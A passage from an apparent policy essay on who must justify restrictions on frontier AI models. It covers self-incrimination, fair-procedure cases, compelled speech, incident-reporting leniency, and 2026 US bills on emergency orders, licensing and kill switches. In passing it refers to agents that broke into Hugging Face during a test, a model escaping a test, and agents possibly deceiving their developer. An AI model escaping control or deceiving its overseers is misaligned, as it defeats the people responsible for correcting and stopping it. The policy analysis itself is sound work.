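American companies have no right to refuse to incriminate themselves. The Supreme Court established this in Hale v. Henkel (1906), and in Braswell v. United States (1988) it held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally. At his trial, prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them. An executive can still refuse to testify if the answers could lead to his prosecution, but in a civil case the court may draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

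European law gives companies somewhat more protection. In Orkem v Commission (1989), the European Commission suspected a French chemicals producer of fixing the price of plastics. The Court of Justice held that the company had to answer factual questions and supply documents, even if its answers and documents helped to prove the breach. But the Commission could not force the company to give answers that amounted to an admission, so the Court struck out questions about the purpose of the measures under investigation.

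This is awkward for a burden of explanation, because the regulator wants to know the company's reasons. Under Orkem, the AI Office could ask OpenAI when staff saw the alert of 27 June and what they did next. It is less clear that it could ask why the company let the test continue, especially if the only possible answers are an excuse or a confession. The AI Office could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for documents in which staff recorded their reasons at the time. A rule requiring developers to write such records would therefore be more useful than a power to ask for reasons afterwards.

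Individuals have stronger rights than companies. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when it took over the drinks company Distillers in 1986. Government inspectors investigating the takeover interviewed him nine times, and he risked up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors later spent three days reading the transcripts to a jury, which convicted him. In Saunders v United Kingdom (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that this use of the transcripts had made his trial unfair. The court didn't object to compulsory interviews in a regulatory investigation, and it said that the right to silence does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

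The Court of Justice extended the protection in 2021, in the case of an Italian whom the markets regulator had fined for refusing to answer questions about insider dealing. It held that individuals may stay silent if their answers could expose them to penalties of a criminal nature. A law that made AI executives sign explanations on oath, as the order to the invented developer would, should therefore bar prosecutors from using a compelled explanation against the person who signed it, except to prove that they lied.

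### Fair procedure

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure the government owes someone before it takes something away. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors: how much the decision matters to the person; how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would help; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge because the dispute depended mainly on medical reports, and he could have a full hearing later and recover any benefits wrongly withheld.

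The three factors give quite different results for a demand to explain and for a suspension.

| Factor | Demand to explain | Suspension of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may lose | Staff time, legal fees and some privacy | Revenue, customers and its position against competitors |
| Risk of a mistake | High, because the regulator asks before it knows, but the developer can correct it by answering | High if the regulator relies on a bad answer alone, and hard to correct |
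| Government's interest | Learning the facts before the records or memories disappear | Preventing harm that nobody may be able to undo |
| Reasonable procedure | A precise written request, time to answer, and a way to object | Notice and a chance to reply first, or a prompt hearing afterwards if there is no time |

In the worked example with invented figures, suspension was worthwhile even though seven in ten suspended developers had done nothing wrong. Those developers would have good reason to insist on a quick hearing.

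Barry v. Barchi (1979) shows how courts combine these points. In 1976, a harness horse finished second in a New York race, and a test afterwards found a drug in its system. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had either drugged the horse or carelessly let someone else do it, and officials suspended him for 15 days. The Supreme Court held that the test and the presumption were enough to justify suspending him before a hearing. But it found it unconstitutional that the state had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing once the suspension began, because he could have served all 15 days before anyone decided whether he was to blame.

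A legislature could likewise presume that a model without a test report is untested, and let a regulator suspend the model's use at once. The regulator would then have to give the developer a hearing within days. China Telecom's case shows that the hearing can sometimes be in writing.

### Searches without a chance to object

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. The city could make hotels keep the register, but an owner had to have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing.

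The Court emphasised how little this would burden the police. An officer could issue a simple administrative subpoena on the spot, without suspecting a crime. If the owner objected, the officer could guard the register until someone ruled on the objection.

An AI regulator could do the equivalent by ordering a developer to preserve its logs while a court considers the developer's objection. If the regulator instead demanded access within the hour and fined the developer for calling a lawyer, it would probably lose in court unless there was an emergency.

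American courts allow surprise inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries. In Patel, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. The exception depends partly on how extensively the government already regulates an industry. Even if frontier AI is more dangerous than a scrapyard, developers that need no licence to train or release a model would have a good argument that the exception doesn't cover them.

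### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer's objection is strongest when a law makes the company publish an opinion it may not hold, such as a warning to customers that its model might cause a catastrophe. Courts are more willing to let the government require factual disclosures. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

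A private report to a regulator interferes less with a company's own message than a public statement does, and agencies routinely collect factual reports about accidents, emissions and sales. A 2022 California law required online services to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were not for publication, because it made companies give opinions about lawful content and then act on them.

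The same year, the court reached a similar conclusion about another California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Both laws concerned what people may say and read online. A question about whether a model broke into a computer is much further from that subject. A developer would have little basis for refusing to supply a dated test log, but might successfully resist a demand to explain how it decides which political statements are extremist.

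### Penalties and juries

In 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It brought the case before one of its own administrative judges and later imposed a $300,000 penalty. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had been entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of cases that common-law courts used to hear. The SEC's accusation closely resembled a common-law fraud claim, and its penalty was meant to punish and deter rather than compensate investors.

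Lower courts then disagreed about whether the FCC could fine companies without a jury trial first. In 2024, the agency had fined four mobile phone companies almost $200 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. In 2025, one appeals court cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine. It compared the FCC's claim to an ordinary negligence case and held that AT&T should have had a jury trial before the agency found it liable. Another court upheld Verizon's $47 million fine because Verizon could have refused to pay, waited for the government to sue, and had a jury trial then. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the two cases together.

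The Supreme Court had already strengthened the position of companies that wait for the government to sue. In McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson (2025), it held that a trial court in an enforcement case need not accept the FCC's interpretation of a statute, even if nobody challenged that interpretation when the agency announced it.

The comparison with negligence matters for AI because a regulator that fined a developer for careless testing would be making much the same kind of accusation. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the agency demand the explanation but requiring it to seek any penalty in federal court, where the developer could choose a jury trial. Jarkesy does not prevent an agency from ordering tests or temporarily banning a model, because these measures govern future conduct and are not money penalties. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, though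 most state constitutions have similar guarantees.

### The reversed burden for senior bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold individual bankers responsible. They tried to fine John Pottage, a senior manager at the Swiss bank UBS, £100,000 for being too slow to fix weak controls. They lost the case in 2012 because a tribunal found that they had not proved his conduct unreasonable.

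A parliamentary commission on banking standards reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to decisions by committees. It wrote that executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see and "promptly donned the blindfolds". It recommended that regulators write down who was responsible for what, and that managers be required to account for failures in their own areas.

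In the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, Parliament moved part of the burden of proof to senior bank managers. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that part of the business would be guilty of misconduct unless he satisfied the regulator that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator would still have to prove the bank's breach and identify the manager.

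The new regime for senior managers was due to start on 7 March 2016. In October 2015, the government announced that it would extend the regime from banks to all authorised financial firms, about 60,000 in total, and would drop the reversed burden of proof. It argued that the burden would be disproportionate for small firms. Banks and their lawyers had complained that the rule was unfair, might conflict with human rights law, and would discourage good candidates from taking senior jobs. They also predicted that managers would spend their time collecting evidence to protect themselves.

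The Labour opposition accused the government of giving in to the banks. Andrew Bailey, who ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, said the change affected process, not substance, because managers would still have to take reasonable steps. The new version, which Parliament passed in May 2016, requires the regulator to prove that the manager did not take those steps.

Bailey had a point, since the burden of persuasion seldom decides a case at the ordinary civil standard. But the reversal would have made managers gather evidence, which is what the banks had complained about. Regulators have disciplined few senior managers since 2016, but that doesn't show the reversed burden would have worked better, because managers may have behaved more carefully or kept better records under either rule.

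The least controversial part of the reform survived, and every senior manager must have a written statement of responsibilities so that a regulator knows whom to ask. An AI regulator could use a similar statement to identify who could have stopped a test or delayed a model's release, without presuming that this person did anything wrong. The government's argument about small firms is also weaker for AI, as long as a rule covers only a few very large developers.

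### Companies that report their own incidents

A duty to explain can put honest developers at a disadvantage. A developer that finds and reports an incident gives the regulator grounds for difficult questions, while a competitor that never looked for incidents faces none.

Suppose outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in five, and the penalty for hiding it is $50 million. Hiding it then costs $10 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money will report a known incident if reporting costs less than that. But if a developer that never searched pays only $15 million when outsiders find the incident, not searching costs it $3 million on average. To make searching worthwhile, the regulator must keep the total cost of searching and reporting below $3 million, or raise the penalty for careless ignorance. Lenient treatment of reports therefore works best alongside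 a duty to search.

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At the time, the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 12 November, the task force considered leniency and discussed how to protect companies that come forward.

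Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies the task force wanted to protect. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026), an unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, because the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing information. Shorouk presents this as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents.

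CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report based on an administration statement, describes one discussion of national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and a separate one about encouraging operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for the victims of attacks. Geller reports that the task force encouraged agencies not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and quotes its reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

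That wording fits a hacked bank much better than a developer whose model escaped from a test. The request most likely covers victims, and treating it as an amnesty for frontier developers would be a mistake. Agencies may also ignore it, since it is only a request. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the statement did not specify which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary.

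Protecting victims makes sense because they did not create the risk, and their records may be the only way to identify the model behind an attack, as Hugging Face's records nearly were. Giving developers the same protection would remove much of their reason to prevent incidents. It might still lead them to disclose some incidents, since they disclosed a few of the year's break-ins only after independent researchers had found them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's framework for the most advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release.

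American aviation offers a compromise. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and it doesn't apply if the FAA has found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine when a developer promptly reports an unintentional escape, while still letting the regulator order the developer to explain and repair the failure.

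### Secrets

An explanation may contain information that competitors, thieves or foreign governments want. A full account of how a developer protects its model weights would also help someone steal them, and the regulator that receives it becomes another target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but warned that they might have had access to it.

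Regulators can often check secret material without keeping it. Inspectors can read logs on the developer's premises and take away only their notes. They can ask for a test's date and result without asking for the dangerous prompts. The European Commission can request documents and demand a model's weights. Demanding weights is much riskier, so the Commission should do it only if it can't get the answer by testing the model on the developer's own computers.

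Companies also have some legal protection for the secrets they give regulators. Monsanto gave the EPA secret data about its pesticides, then sued when Congress let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government might owe Monsanto compensation for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data the company submitted knowing how the EPA might use it. A legislature should therefore decide which parts of an explanation the regulator may publish before the regulator makes its first request.

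### Small developers and open models

If answering a detailed question costs $2 million, a company that spends $2 billion a year on research loses 0.1 per cent of that budget, while one that spends $10 million loses 20 per cent. Small firms may also lack lawyers who can negotiate a narrower request.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying frontier rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, which spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their systems. A rule tied to training compute, like the EU's, covers more companies, including smaller ones, as computing becomes cheaper. Smaller companies could find it expensive even to determine whether the rule covers them, because they would have to know whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training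 data.

A spending threshold is easier to apply and would protect most small firms. But a small company could build something dangerous cheaply, for instance by further training a large company's open model. Regulators could still send such a company a short request about a specific incident, and require regular reports and safety cases only from large developers.

Once a developer has published an open model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer has no logs of what they do with it. It would be unfair to draw an adverse inference from the absence of records the developer never had. The regulator can still ask what tests the developer ran before publication and why it thought the results were good enough. Those questions are more pressing for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw an open model after publication.

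### Political misuse

Officials can use a demand for an explanation to punish a company they dislike. In May 2025, the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. Groups on the right have made similar complaints. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association (NRA) to sue a former New York regulator. The NRA alleged that she had offered to be lenient about insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA.

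AI regulators would have similar opportunities. A White House that disagreed with a developer's politics could demand one explanation after another, each with a short deadline, and then call the answers inadequate. The independence of the officials who assess models is already in doubt. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money. It has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research.

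Written reasons, fixed triggers and quick access to a court all make it harder for a regulator to single out a company. The regulator could also be required to send the same standard questions to every large developer and to give a special justification for any unusual request. These safeguards are less effective against favouritism, because a developer that receives no questions has no reason to go to court. If the regulator had to publish how many requests it sent to each developer and what prompted them, outsiders could at least notice if one company's incidents never led to a request.

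## Who must prove what in American practice and bills

By late 2026, American officials had restricted frontier models and set deadlines for their developers, but Congress had not passed a law specifying who must justify those actions. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, said in July that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, because both were so good at hacking.

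### Restriction by export control

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Its rules also treat giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology as an export. These rules don't stop an American company from serving American customers, but a developer that offers a model online and can't reliably tell which users are American may have to close the service to everyone.

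The department can act quickly and against a single company. In August 2022 it wrote to the chip maker Nvidia that two of its most advanced chips needed a licence for export to China, with immediate effect. Officials cited the risk that the Chinese military would use the chips. They did not have to accuse Nvidia of breaking a rule or give it a hearing first.

Once such a requirement exists, the company has to apply for a licence and persuade officials to grant it. The requirement therefore acts as a prohibition until approval, but officials can impose it overnight on a product people already use. Companies have little recourse in court because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and judicial review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it can't get the usual judicial review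 of whether the evidence was good enough.

How much the department had to tell Anthropic depends on which export power it used. In a letter like the one Nvidia received, it could have named the models and the licence requirement but withheld most of its evidence. A developer that receives such a letter has to propose safeguards without knowing exactly what worried officials. A show-cause order like the one for the invented developer would avoid this problem.

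### What the White House can require

President Trump's June executive order on reviewing models before release requires less. Participation is voluntary, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it doesn't by itself oblige a private company to do anything. The administration's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 also had no legal force of its own.

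A developer may still find it hard to refuse a government that can put its model under export control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already have to persuade officials before releasing a model, without a published standard to meet or a right to a hearing.

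In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the next month the White House created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a study of the risks AI poses in cybersecurity and biosecurity and of the risk of losing control of models, according to their *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

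The task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. This deadline is probably no more binding than its earlier demand that companies report and remedy incidents, for which it named no penalty. The accord is voluntary, and a White House task force has no general power to make private companies hire anyone. A developer that misses the date risks displeasing the administration, which may be enough to make most developers comply. But a developer can easily prove that it hired an auditor without showing that the auditor can see the records that matter.

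A voluntary promise can become binding in other ways. If a developer falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safety work, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. If a large developer writes the promise into its published safety framework, California law requires the developer to keep it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments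 of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it qualified on another ground, for example if the agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

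SB 53 gives officials no special power to demand an explanation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but must prove the violation in court. Other California statutes let the attorney general issue investigative subpoenas, so the state can demand records much as the FTC does.

The law does shift the burden of persuasion in one kind of dispute. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Suppose the employee in the invented example had such a job and was dismissed soon after reporting the untested model. She would first have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

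This is much harder for the employer than the federal rule in Burdine, which only requires the employer to produce evidence of a lawful reason. California's general whistleblower law contains the same two steps, and the state's Supreme Court explained the difference in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022). Wallen Lawson, a PPG paint salesman, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this and later lost his job. PPG blamed his poor sales. A federal judge ruled for the company because Lawson had not shown that its explanation was a pretext. The California court held that he didn't have to show this. Even if his sales were poor, he could win if his reports had contributed to the dismissal and PPG couldn't prove that it would have dismissed him without them.

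As in Danfoss, the employer bears the heavy burden of proof only after the employee's side has made an initial showing. That burden covers only the dismissal, so the developer never has to prove that its team tested the model, although the employee's lawyers may well obtain records that show whether it did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, as Tam notes. Such audits show whether a developer followed its own policy, which officials would otherwise have to ask. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower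 protection.

California may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state unveiled proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

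Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed federal provisions on who must justify a restriction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Obernolte and Trahan among the bill's sponsors and says it was introduced on 23 July. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

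Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The bill requires the risk of such an event to be "foreseeable and material", and "imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending.

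An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent.
2. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order, and must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
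4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting, where agencies use the same standard to suspend suppliers suspected of misconduct, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is well below "more likely than not", the standard for barring a supplier for longer. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. The burden is therefore light, and its main benefit to the developer may be access to the evidence.

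A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself, or the Secretary's position under it, was unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The judge could set the order aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. On those grounds, the challenger normally has to show what the agency got wrong, so the burden the Secretary carried at the hearing would in effect pass to the developer. A judge who thought the model was probably safe might still have to uphold a well-reasoned order.

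If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary used the full 30 days, the decision would come on day 40 of a 45-day order. The Supreme Court objected to a similar delay in Barry v. Barchi, the horse trainer's case. The government would reply that the risk of a catastrophe justifies more delay than horse doping does, and it might win. Still, a decision within ten days would be fairer to a developer that is losing customers, and the Secretary should already have the evidence.

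The bill would also stop the government from choosing an easier route by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export law for that purpose. It could try to cite another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, but the ban would cover actions based even in "substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

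### Explanations without consequences

Outside emergencies, Obernolte's text comes close to imposing a burden of explanation on the largest developers. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The licensed organisation that assesses such a developer would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to say in writing what it will do about them. The organisation would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. The whole exchange would go to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report.

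A developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it doesn't respond or if it misrepresents something to the department, but not merely because the organisation finds its plans inadequate. It could therefore comply by truthfully writing that it intends to do nothing, unless another rule required the correction. The organisation must refer the matter to the Secretary for a possible emergency order only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must do so within 72 hours.

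The incident rules are stronger than California's. Any loss of control would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. The 72-hour deadline would run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so developers would gain less by not looking closely. Under that wording, the government could have argued that OpenAI's deadline began with the alert of 27 June, since staff may have had the facts even if they drew no conclusion from them.

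Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill does let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But skipping a test is not such an incident, so the employee in the invented example could not use that channel to report it.

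The bill would replace much of the state legislation. States could not impose new duties on developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. SB 53's rule about dismissed whistleblowers might survive because it does not directly concern any of those subjects. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

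Trahan changed course in November with a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports. The revised bill would also add catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

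### Approval, shutdown or a judge

The other federal proposals differ in who must act first. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verifying. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them.

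The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight.

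The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran in July, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

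Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to ask a judge for a restriction. The table compares these proposals with export controls. A dash marks each point that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't cover.

| Power or proposal | Trigger | First mover | Who carries the burden | Standard | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A risk that officials see in an export | Commerce Department | Developer, to get a licence | Officials' judgement | None, unless officials set one | Very limited |
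| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary at the hearing, in effect the developer in court | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | After a final order |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Dangerous models, with self-improvement as an added risk | Commerce Department | — | — | — | — |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Developer, by seeking approval | Probably the developer | — | — | — |
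| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Government evaluators and the Secretary | — | Federal safety standards | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident outside testing | Developer reports, then Homeland Security orders | — | — | 15 days to report | — |
| Anthropic's draft | — | Government, by going to a judge | Government | — | — | A judge decides on the restriction |

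The proposals differ mainly in what happens to a model while nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Under MONITOR it stays unreleased, while under Anthropic's draft it stays in use until the government has enough evidence to persuade a judge. The July FRONTIER text lets the Secretary stop it at once, but the restriction expires unless the government can justify it.

A slow licensing office would therefore cost developers money and keep useful models from the public, while a slow court would leave a dangerous model running. But under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. Getting evidence is harder. In June 2026, only OpenAI could have told a judge what its agents were doing. A law that sends the government to court also needs to give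 officials strong powers to demand information, or they will have no evidence to present.

MONITOR has the opposite strength, because a developer that wants approval has a strong reason to produce its records. It also has the usual weaknesses of licensing. For true emergencies, FRONTIER's approach seems the most sensible of the three, provided Congress lets courts review provisional orders sooner.

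None of these proposals is law. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, and the Republican chairman of the House energy and commerce committee has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

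### The invented developer under three bills

Suppose the hypothetical developer is large enough for every rule in these bills to apply, and its new model counts as a frontier model. Its staff have used the model for eight weeks, and there is no test report.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary probably couldn't issue an emergency order, because that requires "adequate evidence" and a missing report doesn't show that the model could help to kill 50 people. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment straight away. The licensed organisation carrying it out would have access to the logs, the messages and the staff, and could find out within days whether the tests took place. If they didn't, the developer would have broken its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day, or $56 million for the eight weeks. The government would have to prove the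 breach in court, and staff could keep using the model in the meantime.

If MONITOR requires approval only for release, it might have no effect at first. Once the developer applied to release the model, the developer would be responsible for dealing with the missing tests. It could run them then, and officials might approve the model without ever learning what happened during the eight weeks. If the bill also covers internal use, the developer has broken the law simply by using the model without approval, and nobody has to establish whether the tests took place.

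SAFE would largely remove the dispute. Government evaluators would have to test the model before staff used it, so they would know whether the tests had been run. The developer could no longer say that its team had run them and forgotten to write them up. But the evaluators would have to know that the model exists. If managers called it a small update to an older model and didn't mention it, the evaluators would need the computing records to notice, and the employee who supplied those records would matter as much as before. The testing rules would also probably not start until 18 months after the law passes, so the dispute could still arise before then.
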